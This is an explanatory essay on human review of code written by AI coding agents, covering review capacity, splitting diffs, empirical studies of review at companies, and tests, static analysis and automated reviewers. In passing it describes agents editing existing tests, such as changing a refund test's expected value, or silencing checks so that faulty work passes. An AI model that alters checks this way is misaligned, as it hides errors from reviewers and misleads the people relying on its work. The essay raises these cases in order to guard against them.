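A reviewer can also look at a faulty line and accept it. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a change that came with a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the surrounding code was complex. Whether the revision was labeled as written by a person or by an AI made no detectable difference.

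An earlier laboratory study by Tang and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, people who knew that code came from an AI searched and verified more, and found the work more demanding. Both results could be right, because Tang's study concerns how much people checked and the other concerns what they decided. Both studies also used small pieces of code, where reviewers are unlikely to run out of attention.

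A label saying "written by AI" may get reviewers to look harder, but it shouldn't be the main safeguard. Simpler code is probably a better one. Splitting the change might also help if it leaves reviewers with less to keep in mind at once, although the experiment varied the complexity of the code, not the size of the change.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how many planted defects reviewers find in agents' pull requests of different sizes, though it wouldn't be hard to run. For now, any catch rate for agent-written diffs is a guess, including the ones in the example below.

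#### Choosing what to read

When there is too much to read, people read selectively. Newman and colleagues asked reviewers which strategies they use to ration their attention:

| Strategy | Share who use it |
|---|---|
| Concentrate on certain things within a PR | 57% |
| Look a PR over first, then review it in depth, wait or skip it | 41% |
| Review the most important PRs first | 40% |
| Leave out comments on minor issues | 38% |
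| Judge the risk of a PR and adjust the effort | 36% |
| Set aside more time for review | 34% |
| Review a smaller part of the codebase | 30% |
| Do related reviews together | 21% |

Respondents rated concentrating on certain things and setting aside more time as the most helpful, but the estimates overlap too much to support a ranking. The researchers also did not measure which errors respondents caught.

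Selective reading works if the reviewer can tell where errors are likely to be. With human authors, people often judged this from the author's record. One interviewee said that this no longer works, and that every PR now needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get. Silent errors are even harder to locate. A sensible reviewer of the shop's export would concentrate on the new export function, skim the tests, and probably miss the refund. Tools that direct reviewers to risky code can miss such errors too if they flag the wrong places.

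If one agentic session produces four pull requests, the same person should probably review all four within a day or two, while they still remember how the parts fit together.

### Ten sessions with small or large diffs

Small differences in review add up over many sessions. Suppose each session leaves 4 silent errors, the earlier estimate for 400 independent steps, and a reviewer catches 60% of them if the work arrives in small diffs and 20% if it arrives in one large diff. All these numbers are assumptions.

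| | Small diffs | One large diff |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors per session | 4 | 4 |
| Caught in review | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Merged per session | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Merged after ten sessions | 16 | 32 |

With s sessions, e errors per session and a catch rate of c, the number of merged errors is s × e × (1 − c). Tripling the catch rate from 20% to 60% therefore only halves that number.

The errors pile up because a diff shows changed lines and little else. If the wrong refund total gets past review in the third session, the fourth session's diff may contain a new call to `order_total()`, but it won't contain the faulty line inside that function. In practice, reviewers get one chance to catch each error, and after that somebody has to find it another way.

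The result depends heavily on the two catch rates. In di Biase and colleagues' experiment, reviewers found 48% of the defects in the undivided change and 40% in the divided one. At those rates, reviewers would miss 21 errors across ten sessions if the changes were left whole and 24 if they were split. The change in that experiment was already small, so it isn't a fair test of splitting a 400-line diff, but it shows that splitting isn't guaranteed to help.

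Splitting a change also doesn't reduce the amount of reading. Ten sessions of 400 lines each produce 4,000 lines, which take 20 hours to review at 200 lines an hour. If reviewers miss more errors in large diffs only because they rush, giving them more time and a few breaks would work as well as splitting. But more time won't be enough if they miss errors because they can't keep nine files in their head.

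There is more to gain if the review happens while the work is still going on. Take the earlier estimates with feedback, 12.7 errors for one session of 400 steps and 5.2 for four sessions of 100, and add the review rates above:

- One long session and one large diff: 12.7 × 0.8 = 10.2 errors merged.
- Four short sessions, each with a small diff reviewed before the next begins: 5.2 × 0.4 = 2.1 errors merged.

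That is a fivefold difference. Shorter sessions account for a factor of about 2.4, and better review for a factor of 2. A team that lets the agent run for 400 steps and splits the diff afterwards gets only the benefit of better review. The real advantage would be smaller, because the errors that reviewers miss stay in the code and can still cause errors in the next session.

### Where to cut

The worst way to split 400 lines is to cut them into four lots of 100. A function may then end up in one PR and the only code that uses it in another, and the reviewer can't judge either. Each piece should do something that a person can check by itself. The shop's session could become four pull requests:

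| PR | Content | Lines | What the reviewer has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests for the rules: refunds count, no email addresses, one row per order | 60 | Are these the results the shop wants? |
| 2 | Refactoring: move the calculation of totals into a shared function | 90 | Does everything behave as before? |
| 3 | The export function | 170 | Does it pass the tests from PR 1, and what does it do when something fails? |
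| 4 | The button and the customer names | 80 | Does the page do what the user asked? |

PRs 3 and 4 follow behaviour. Each adds something that a user could notice, together with whatever code it needs.

PR 2 contains only the refactoring, and this is where the split would have helped most in the shop. A refactoring must not change any results, so no existing test should need a new expected value. The refund test's new value could look like part of the new feature in the original diff, but it would contradict the title of a PR called "move totals, no change in behaviour".

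PR 1 puts the tests first, so that the reviewer agrees on the right answers before seeing any code that might suggest wrong ones. The tests for the export can't pass yet, because the export doesn't exist. In pytest, a common testing tool for Python, the developer can mark them as expected failures:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, reason="export not built yet")
def test_export_has_no_email_addresses():
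    from shop.export import export_orders
    assert "@" not in export_orders(october_orders)
```

With `strict=True`, the test run fails as soon as a marked test starts to pass. PR 3 then has to remove the marks, and it shouldn't change anything else in those tests.

Each piece also needs a few sentences of explanation. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests written by AI. Respondents were willing to put effort into reviewing a PR if it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and somebody who would maintain the code. A correct change without these can still be hard to review.

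The simplest approach is to ask the agent for one piece at a time and stop the session after each. If the work is already finished, the developer can rebuild it in pieces from the session's branch. To make PR 2 on top of PR 1:

```
git switch -c export-2-totals export-1-tests
git restore --source=export-session -- shop/totals.py shop/orders.py
```

If a file contains changes for several PRs, `git restore -p` lets the developer choose block by block which changes go into each one. The test suite should run on every PR, because code that worked as a whole may fail once it is split.

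An agent can do this cutting as well, but it may rewrite code along the way. Comparing the last piece with the original session shows whether it did:

```
git diff export-session export-4-button
```

The only differences should be deliberate corrections, such as putting the refund test back to 80.

Splitting a change can create extra work. If the reviewer asks for a different totals function in PR 2, PRs 3 and 4 may have to change too, and those changes also need checking. This is another reason to have the lower PRs reviewed early.

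A team can also refuse large changes outright. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 18% of respondents had used or seen a block on PRs above a certain size or complexity, and 11% counted it among the two most helpful measures. More respondents had used or seen self-review by the author before submission (41%), and more counted it among the two most helpful (27%). A block is easy to enforce, but a developer whose change exceeds the limit may just split the diff at an arbitrary point.

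### When every piece is right and the design is wrong

A serious objection to splitting a change into pieces is that reviewers may check each piece without asking whether the whole change is needed. Suppose the shop already sends its orders to an accounting program every night, and that program can produce the same spreadsheet. The reviewer of PR 3 confirms that the export function is correct, but nobody asks whether the shop needs it. By the time somebody does, the team has merged three of the four pieces and doesn't want to throw them away.

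Agents may make this more likely because starting a change with them takes so little effort. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 44% agreed that authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. If more of the design discussion happens in review, splitting a change into pieces keeps reviewers from seeing the design they are trying to assess. The higher rate of later bug fixes after very small PRs fits this worry, though it has other possible explanations.

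The objection is right about small pieces, but a large diff isn't much better. A reader would have to work out the whole design from 400 lines in nine files, and nothing in the diff shows that the accounting program could do the job instead.

A short plan is a better place to discuss it. Before the agent writes any code, the developer writes down what the user should be able to do, where the main parts will go, which alternatives they rejected, and which pull requests will follow. Half a page would be enough for the shop. The reviewer reads the plan first and then the pull requests. One engineering manager among the interviewees asks his team to write such a document and keep it with the change. Giving reviewers more context about the author's intent was one of the most popular measures in the survey, with 26% placing it among their top two.

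Some errors won't show up in the plan. PR 2 might return totals in each order's own currency, while PR 3 treats them as euros. Each PR passes its own tests, and the error appears only when the two are combined. The last PR should therefore include a test that runs the complete path, from a foreign order with a refund to the finished spreadsheet. The reviewer should also look over the combined diff once, without rereading every line, for problems that no single PR could show, such as two functions that do the same job or an export function that grew in every PR.

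## Working out how much human review a team needs

Splitting a change makes it easier to check, but somebody still has to read every line. How long that takes depends on how much code the team changes and how fast its reviewers read:

reviewer-hours needed = changed lines / review rate

Suppose ten engineers and their agents produce 5,000 changed lines a day. At 200 lines an hour, a pace that has some support from studies of human-written code, reading everything once takes 25 hours, or 2.5 hours per engineer a day. If each engineer has one hour a day for review, the team can read 2,000 lines, or 40% of the changes.

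The other 3,000 lines can wait a day or two, but the backlog grows by the same amount every day. After 20 working days it would reach 60,000 lines, which would take 300 hours to read. To stop the backlog growing, the team has to write less, review for longer, read faster or merge code that nobody has read. If nobody decides which, reviewers will probably read faster or the team will merge unread code.

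The formula gives a minimum because it counts only one person reading each line once. If reviewers send back a fifth of the code and then read it again, the 25 hours become 30. If two people have to approve every change, the total doubles.

A team can get its own number of changed lines from Git:

```
git log --first-parent --since="4 weeks ago" --numstat --format= main -- . ':!*.lock' |
  awk '{n += $1 + $2} END {print n}'
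```

This adds up the lines added and removed on the shared branch over four weeks. It leaves out files ending in `.lock`, which tools generate to record library versions. An edited line counts twice, once as removed and once as added. The total also leaves out PRs that reviewers read and rejected.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) is the most detailed record of a shortfall. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged PRs per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for the AI tools and did not limit their use.

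The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level at April 2026 usage. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and other statistical methods gave smaller estimates. The median PR also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into more pieces.

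The average developer's changes rose from 5,246 lines a month to 12,505, or from about 250 lines a day to 600 in a month of 21 working days. At 200 lines an hour, the time needed to read each developer's daily changes would rise from 1.2 hours to 3. The 500 lines per engineer in the example above are therefore realistic for a company that uses agents heavily.

Total PR volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Since output per developer roughly doubled, the number of active developers must also have grown about 1.5-fold. The company seems to have gained reviewers only as fast as it gained developers.

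The share of PRs with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive reviews, those with a written comment from a person, fell from 39% of PRs to 21%. Automated reviewers, meanwhile, went from covering about 19% of PRs to about 84%. The percentages understate the change because the total was growing so fast. For every 100 PRs at the start, there were about 310 at the end:

| | At the start | April 2026 |
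|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

These counts are approximate, since the starting dates for the volume and the percentages may not match exactly, but they show that people commented on more PRs than before. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer stayed nearly the same. This fits the study's finding that the median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout. The rest of the increase was in silent approvals, which roughly doubled per reviewer, and in PRs without any human review, which increased about ninefold.

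A reviewer who approves a PR without comment may have read it carefully and found no problems. But reviewers who have twice as many PRs to approve, each larger than before, probably read them less closely.

The company's overall merge times did not show some of this. He and colleagues measured the time from first commit to merge. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of PRs took about 66 hours or more, and that threshold then fell. Among PRs with a substantive review, the threshold rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. Merging got faster again largely because more PRs skipped substantive review, so a manager who tracked only the time to merge would have seen an improvement.

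### Why steady revert rates don't prove quality

The company's quality measures hardly changed, although less review should let more errors through. The share of PRs that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After merging a PR labeled as AI-authored, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but their likelihood of opening a new feature there rose by almost the same amount. They were busier in general, and the researchers found no sign of extra repair work.

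He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their measures cover a short period and leave out outages, unnoticed defects, and code that has become hard to maintain. The share of reverts can also fall because the number of other PRs rises. The company applied the AI label itself, perhaps more often to safer changes.

The test for follow-up fixes is especially imprecise. A developer who opens 44 PRs a month will often fix something in the same repository within a week, whatever they merged before. A fix followed 45.5% of PRs in the comparison group. The researchers had no data on which files each PR touched, so they couldn't tell whether a fix was related to the earlier change.

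Less reassuringly, bug-fix PRs per developer had grown 2.6-fold at April 2026 usage levels, compared with 1.8-fold for all PRs. The data don't show whether developers were fixing old defects they'd never had time for or repairing new code from the agents.

### Hundreds of companies where review became slower

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, seem to have found the opposite in a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. After companies adopted coding agents, they found, review took longer and produced more comments. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Jellyfish said a preliminary version of the paper covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies.

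Later versions use more data and give different figures. The October column below follows Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The November column follows *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* by Woodruff (2026), who read the 14 November revision.

| After adopting agents | October version | 14 November revision |
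|---|---|---|
| Companies in the data | Over 700, to March 2026 | 655, to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| PRs | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | +49%, from submission to merge | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per PR | +35% | +38.6% |
| Effort put into review | Share of employees who review: +14% | Labor devoted to review: +43.4% |
| Finished work | No significant change | Resolved tasks +13.7%, a borderline result |

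TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* adds that the average time from submission to merge rose from 7.03 days to 10.48 in the October version. The article's summary gives the rise in comments as 49%, but the correct figure is the 35% in its main text.

Most of the extra three and a half days is not reading time. The November revision divides the delay into the wait for a reviewer, which grew by 59.9%, and the review itself, which grew by 58.5%. The review period probably also includes nights, other work and time for the author to make corrections.

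Longer waits also mean more unfinished work. By Little's law, a rule of queueing theory, the average number of items waiting equals the number that arrive per day times the average number of days each one stays. A company with 23% more PRs, each open 49% longer, would have about 83% more open at any time. Each open PR can become outdated or conflict with another while it waits.

The October version also found that reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of PRs for corrections. Together with the extra comments, this suggests that reviewers were working harder on each change. The extra comments are weaker evidence on their own, because AI tools wrote about 23% of review comments by March 2026. If the 35% rise includes those comments, and AI had written almost none before, comments by people rose by only about 4%.

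Bug reports per developer showed no significant change. Woodruff had recently claimed that most teams were starting to approve code with little scrutiny, but he withdrew the claim after reading the revision. He also points out that the paper has no data on outages, and that companies that pay to have their engineering measured may be more disciplined than most.

### Why the two studies may differ

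The simplest explanation is the amount of extra code. Chen and Stratton's companies produced about 44% more lines and put about 43% more labor into review, so the effort per line stayed roughly the same. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of lines grew about 3.5-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. An organization can probably absorb a third more PRs by letting people wait and moving some staff, but three times as many PRs require something more drastic.

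The company had also announced a target for merged PRs, which gave everyone a reason to merge them quickly. Towards the end of the study, it began sending some PRs through AI review and automatic approval. That was a policy decision, and another company with the same workload might have chosen differently.

The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. In He and colleagues' data, PRs with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other PRs of similar size, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Both studies therefore found slower review with more comments. They differ on how many changes get that kind of review, which an average doesn't show. If ten PRs get one comment each, the average is 1. If five get three comments each and the other five get none, the average rises to 1.5 while the share of PRs with any comments halves. Something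 like this happened at the company, where the average number of comments rose after the announcement even as the share of PRs with a substantive review fell by almost half.

A team whose output has risen by a third should mainly expect longer waits, as Chen and Stratton found, but one whose output has tripled should check how many of its PRs nobody reads. The share of PRs with a human review at each of the 655 companies would show how common unread PRs are.

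### Whether review is the real constraint

Some people doubt that review is what holds teams back. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* argues that product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance, infrastructure and release processes were always the limits on shipping software, so faster coding only adds to the work waiting at those stages. It cites data on 28 million automated build and test runs, in which activity on developers' own branches rose sharply while activity on the main branch stayed flat or fell.

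There is good evidence that much of the additional code never becomes additional software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on their use of AI tools. Among developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, commits rose by 180%, but projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. The number of new apps also rose in four app marketplaces, but total usage did not increase.

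Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At 0.25, if AI work became half as expensive relative to human work, teams would use only about 19% more of it for each hour of human work. At an elasticity of 1, they would use twice as much. A simplified version of the formula shows what this means for output, with A for AI effort, H for human effort and equal weight on both:

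output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

If human and AI effort both start at 1 and human effort stays there, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%. No amount of AI effort raises it by more than 26%.

But the human effort in this estimate includes much more than review. For interactive agents, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. The biggest drop comes between writing code and opening a pull request, before any reviewer is involved. Slow review can explain at most part of the later drop from 65% to 20%.

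Claims about wasted code can also be overstated. *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from the analytics company GitClear showing that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users but gained only about 12% in productivity over a year. It concludes that teams generate four times the code for about a tenth more value. But the first figure compares two groups of people, who may have differed before AI arrived, and the second compares AI users with their own past productivity, so the two can't be combined to support that conclusion.

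How much a team could gain from faster review depends on its share of the total time. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog post about Demirer and colleagues' paper, makes the connection to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a stage takes up a share P of the time and becomes S times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − P) + P/S)

If a feature takes ten days from idea to release and review accounts for one of them, eliminating review time would make the process only 1.11 times as fast. If review accounts for four days, the factor is 1.67. In their November revision, Chen and Stratton firmly conclude that review is the constraint. In their simulation, software output is 57.8% higher by 2031 if review keeps its current pace and 341.4% higher if it speeds up as much as coding. This five-year model projection is the least certain result in the paper,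 and other constraints could well limit output long before it quadruples.

The objection is probably right about speed for many teams, but that doesn't make unread code any safer. If a team ships slowly because it can't decide which features to build, the code it merges in the meantime still contains errors that only a reader might find. The objection is a good reason to write less code, since extra code waiting for a product decision uses up review hours and delivers nothing.

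### Only some people can review a given change

The calculation at the start gave ten engineers an hour each and treated those hours as interchangeable. In Chen and Stratton's November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff adds that a reviewer picked at random would have known the code in 17.2% of cases. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the second may be the share of reviews done by people who didn't know the code. Either way, companies prefer reviewers who know the code.

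A team can be severely short of review time in one part of its code even when the total looks manageable. Suppose 3,000 of the team's 5,000 daily lines are in the billing system, which only two of the ten engineers understand. Reading those lines takes 15 hours, but the pair have only two hours a day for review between them, enough for 13% of the billing changes. The other eight can read 80% of everything else. The team still reads 40% of its daily lines overall, but it reads the smallest share in the billing system, where a mistake costs money.

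The problem gets worse if the same two people write the billing changes, because neither can review their own. Agents can also shrink the group of people able to review the code over time. People usually know a function after writing it by hand, but if they accept it from an agent after a quick look, they may not be able to review the next change to it.

A team should therefore do the calculation separately for each major part of its code, using the number of changed lines, the number of people who could explain how that part works, and the hours those people have. Pairing an expert with a learner on billing reviews takes extra hours at first, but it is one of the few ways to increase capacity there.

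### Capping output at what reviewers can read

The most direct response to a shortfall is to produce less code. The programmers Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher have both argued that agents should produce only as much as people can review. For the ten engineers with one review hour each, that limit would be 2,000 lines a day, or 200 per person. Woodruff suggests generating half as much code, capping the size of each change, and having authors review their own generated code before anyone else sees it.

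If most extra code never leads to a release, as Demirer and colleagues' figures suggest, a team that cuts from 500 lines to 200 might lose much less than 60% of what users would notice. The loss depends on whether the team drops the right things. A cap can encourage this, because a developer who can submit only 200 lines has a reason to leave out features that nobody asked for.

A cap also shifts some of the work of review to the author. An agent lets an author produce 400 lines in minutes, while the reviewer needs two hours to read them. In Rahman, Alam and colleagues' survey, qualities such as a limited scope and extra evidence made practitioners willing to review AI-written PRs. These qualities all take work from the author. A cap gives the author a reason to do that work, because a PR that comes back for corrections uses up part of the allowance.

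But counting lines is a poor way to enforce it. Tests count as lines too, so a strict cap discourages people from writing them, and it rewards dense code that takes longer to read. Limiting the number of open PRs avoids most of these problems. If a team reviews 10 PRs a day and has 30 open, Little's law gives an average wait of three days. With a limit of 10 open PRs, the wait is one day. A developer who reaches the limit has to help clear the queue before starting another session. The team also needs a rule about PR size, or people will submit fewer, larger PRs.

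The strongest argument against capping how much code a team writes is that a company writing half as much as its rivals may fall behind if their unread code turns out to be good enough. Nobody has compared similar teams with and without a cap, so the case for a cap rests on reasoning about queues and on the weak link between code written and software released.

### Moving hours from writing to reading

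Capping how much code engineers write frees time, some of which can go into review. Suppose each of the ten engineers has six hours a day for writing and reviewing code, and now spends five hours writing 500 lines and one hour reviewing 200. If each moves one hour from writing to reviewing, they can write 400 lines and review 400. All the code is then reviewed, and output falls by 20%, instead of the 60% it would fall if they cut output to 200 lines and kept review at one hour.

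In general, if an engineer produces p lines per hour of writing and reads r lines per hour of review, the two are in balance when review takes up p / (p + r) of the time. With a reading pace of 200 lines an hour and six hours a day, this gives:

| Lines produced per hour of writing | Hours of review per day | Lines written and read per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 100 | 2 | 400 |
| 200 | 3 | 600 |
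| 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 |

An agent that speeds up writing tenfold, from 100 lines an hour to 1,000, increases the amount of reviewed code only 2.5 times. However fast the agent gets, the total can't exceed 1,200 lines, the amount an engineer could read in six hours without writing anything. The figures in the lower rows are also optimistic, since few people could read carefully for four or five hours every day.

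Companies seem to be making this shift. Chen and Stratton estimate in their November revision that labor devoted to coding fell by 22.7% while review labor rose by 43.4%. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer also advises organizations to move resources towards the end of the process, where developers merge, release and maintain software.

The cost of review is easy to leave out of a budget for coding agents because it doesn't appear on an invoice. At the company with the doubling target, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. The average developer was also changing about 7,300 more lines a month, which would take an extra 36 hours to read. At an assumed $75 an hour, that reading would cost $2,700, about three times as much as the tool.

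Hiring helps less than the formula suggests, because new engineers can't review billing changes until they know the billing system, and they will also write code that needs review. The company's 1.5-fold growth in reviewers didn't narrow the gap, since the number of authors grew just as fast.

### Reading the riskiest changes first

A team that can't write less code or review more of it can still choose which code to leave unread. Suppose 1,000 of its 5,000 daily lines deal with payments, access rights or personal data, and the rest are less sensitive. Assume that all the code has one silent error per 100 lines, and that a reviewer catches half the errors in the code they read. Assume also that each error does 10 units of harm in sensitive code and 1 unit elsewhere. Without review, the day's errors would do 140 units of harm.

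With ten hours of review, the team can read 2,000 lines:

| How the team chooses | Sensitive lines read | Other lines read | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 400 | 1,600 | 28 units |
| Sensitive code first | 1,000 | 1,000 | 55 units |
| Sensitive code first, but it recognizes only half | 500 | 1,500 | 32.5 units |

Good ranking doubles the benefit of the same ten hours without slowing anyone down. But the team loses most of that gain if it fails to recognize half of the sensitive code. The shop's altered refund test, for example, would probably have counted as a low-risk edit.

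Ranking changes by what the code affects is safer than ranking them by how they look. A rule requiring human review of every change to the order total functions and their tests would cover the refund test, which would go unreviewed if all test files were exempt.

He and colleagues recommend that teams decide in advance which PRs may merge without human review, set targets for review coverage and depth alongside output targets, and track which code people no longer read. Deciding in advance matters because a reviewer with a long queue at the end of the day is likely to judge more changes harmless than they would have that morning.

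Written rules also make it clear how much code no colleague will read. In the example, even perfect ranking leaves 3,000 such lines a day, which contain about 30 silent errors and get only automated checks.

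## Choosing which checks to give to tests and automated reviewers

The ten engineers in the last example leave 3,000 lines a day to automated checks. How safe that is depends on where each check's standard of correct behaviour comes from. A crash is an error in any program, but a check can catch a wrong discount only if somebody has written down what the shop wants in a form that a machine can compare with the code.

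### Tests that existed before the session

Existing tests record behaviour that somebody wanted before the agent started, so they are good at catching regressions. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, running the original tests after every turn prevented most of DeepSeek-V3's regressions. Old tests can't catch faults in new behaviour. The shop had no tests for spreadsheets, so its suite would pass whether or not the export contained email addresses.

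Old tests also lose their value if the agent edits them. A team can guard against this by running the earlier versions against the new code, in a separate copy of the project:

```
git worktree add --detach ../old-tests HEAD
cd ../old-tests
git restore --source=main...HEAD -- tests/
pytest
```

The third line restores the tests to how they were when the session's branch split off from `main`. In the shop example, the refund test expects 80 again and fails. Some failures will be expected, because a user asked for a rule to change. A person has to decide whether each failure is expected, but that takes far less reading than reviewing the whole diff.

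### Tests that the agent writes

If an agent misunderstands a request, the same misunderstanding can shape both the code and the test. Suppose the developer asks for "the month's orders" and means orders that customers placed in that month. The agent takes it to mean orders they paid for:

```python
def orders_for_month(orders, month):
    return [o for o in orders if o.paid_at.month == month]

def test_leaves_out_orders_from_other_months():
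    order = Order(placed_at=date(2026, 10, 31), paid_at=date(2026, 11, 2))
    assert order not in orders_for_month([order], month=10)
```

The test passes, and it would fail if somebody corrected the function.

Tests that an agent writes for its own code still catch slips, like a wrong comparison sign. As an invented example, suppose that of 100 functions, 80 are right, 10 contain a slip and 10 rest on a misunderstanding of the requirements. If the agent's tests catch eight of the slips and none of the misunderstandings, 92 functions pass and 12 of those, or 13%, are faulty. If someone who understood the requirements wrote the tests, and those tests caught eight of each kind of fault, 84 functions would pass and about 5% of them would be faulty. More tests from the same agent wouldn't bring the 13% below about 11%, because the ten misunderstandings would remain.

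A person should therefore read the expected results in the agent's tests, even when they don't have time to read the code. For example, if an order from 31 October is wrongly left out of October's file, the mistake is easier to notice in the test than in the function. For a bug fix, it also helps to run the new test on the old code. If the test passes there too, it doesn't show that the fix works.

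### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how much can still be wrong with code that passes its tests. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, which scores an agent's fix with tests from the project. Four maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

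The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the AI results by that rate, so a model whose work was accepted as often as the human changes would score 100%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written PRs that passed the tests. The average merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

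Not all the rejected changes contained silent errors. The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the change didn't properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality includes code that works but nobody wants to maintain.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. But the tasks were small, with an average human fix of about 17 lines, and the agents hadn't written the tests. A pass on the agent's own tests after a 400-line session is probably weaker evidence than a pass in the study.

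OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. In a small sample, METR found this problem in only one issue in 27. When an agent's fix fails such a test, a person has to decide whether the fix or the test is wrong, because the agent can change either one to match the other.

### Type checks and static analysis

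A type checker checks that code uses each value as the right kind of value, such as a number or a date. Type checking is one form of static analysis, which examines code without running it. Static analysis tools check lines that no test runs, and their rules don't depend on how the agent understood the request.

One common rule finds the ignored exception in the shop's export. With Ruff, a free checker for Python, the command is:

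```
ruff check --select S110,S112 shop/
```

The rule flags error handlers that ignore the error and continue. But the agent could satisfy it by setting the exchange rate to 1 whenever the service fails, and then the file would list orders with wrong amounts instead of leaving them out.

Types can prevent some mix-ups if the team defines them narrowly enough. If euros and amounts in the order's own currency had separate types, a type checker would report code that passes one where the other belongs. It wouldn't find the missing refund, because 80 and 100 are both valid amounts in the same currency.

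A person still has to read any place where the agent switched a check off. This lists the usual markers in Python:

```
git diff main...HEAD | grep -E '^\+.*(noqa|type: ignore)'
```

Changes to the tools' configuration files need the same attention, because one line there can disable a rule for the whole project.

### Property-based tests and formal proof

An ordinary test checks one example. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to look for an exception. The discount in DAPLab's catalogue should apply to the whole cart, so the price should depend only on the cart's total. With the Python library Hypothesis, a test of that rule looks like this:

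```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(1, 100), min_size=1))
def test_price_depends_only_on_cart_total(prices):
    assert checkout(prices) == checkout([sum(prices)])
```

The agent's version takes 10% off each item above $40. It charges $41 for a cart with items at $1 and $40 but $36.90 for a cart with one item at $41, so the test fails without anyone having to think of these carts in advance.

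Property-based testing finds faults that appear with unusual combinations of input, provided the tool generates those combinations. It can't find a fault that the property allows. For example, a checkout function that gave everybody 50% off would pass this test. A person has to read the properties, ask what wrong behaviour they would allow, and check that the generated inputs include awkward cases such as refunds.

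A formal proof covers every permitted input. Someone writes a specification in a mathematical language, and a proof checker confirms that the code satisfies it. For `order_total`, the specification might say that the result equals the item prices minus all refunds. A proof would then rule out the refund error. But if the agent also writes the specification and leaves out refunds, the proof can succeed even though the function is wrong.

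A proof also holds only under its assumptions. It may assume that the exchange-rate service always responds, which is false in the shop. So a person has to read the specification and the assumptions, and check that the agent hasn't marked any step as true without proving it. This effort makes sense for a short calculation that many other functions use, but much less for the layout of a PDF.

### How accurate automated reviewers are

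An automated reviewer can comment on problems that no fixed rule covers, such as a function that doesn't do what its description says. At the company that doubled its output, these reviewers already check most pull requests.

In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) tested two automated reviewers at Meta, the company's existing AI reviewer and Spotlight. Spotlight picks out the few regions of a diff that most need a person's attention. Its first pass proposes regions that may have problems with, for example, correctness, security or performance. Its second pass discards any proposal that is wrong, too vague to act on, or not serious enough for a senior engineer to accept. Spotlight then ranks the rest by severity and explains each one.

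The test used 298 diffs that engineers had written with AI assistants. In 208 of them, human reviewers had found at least one real issue. The other 90 were final versions in which the author had resolved the reviewers' comments. Precision is the share of an automated reviewer's findings that match a known issue, and recall is the share of known issues that it finds.

| | Existing AI reviewer | Spotlight |
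|---|---|---|
| Faulty diffs flagged | 23.9% | 58.2% |
| Faulty diffs where one of the top five findings was in the right place | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Precision on faulty diffs | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Recall on faulty diffs | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Precision on all diffs | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Recall on all diffs | 25.5% | 25.4% |
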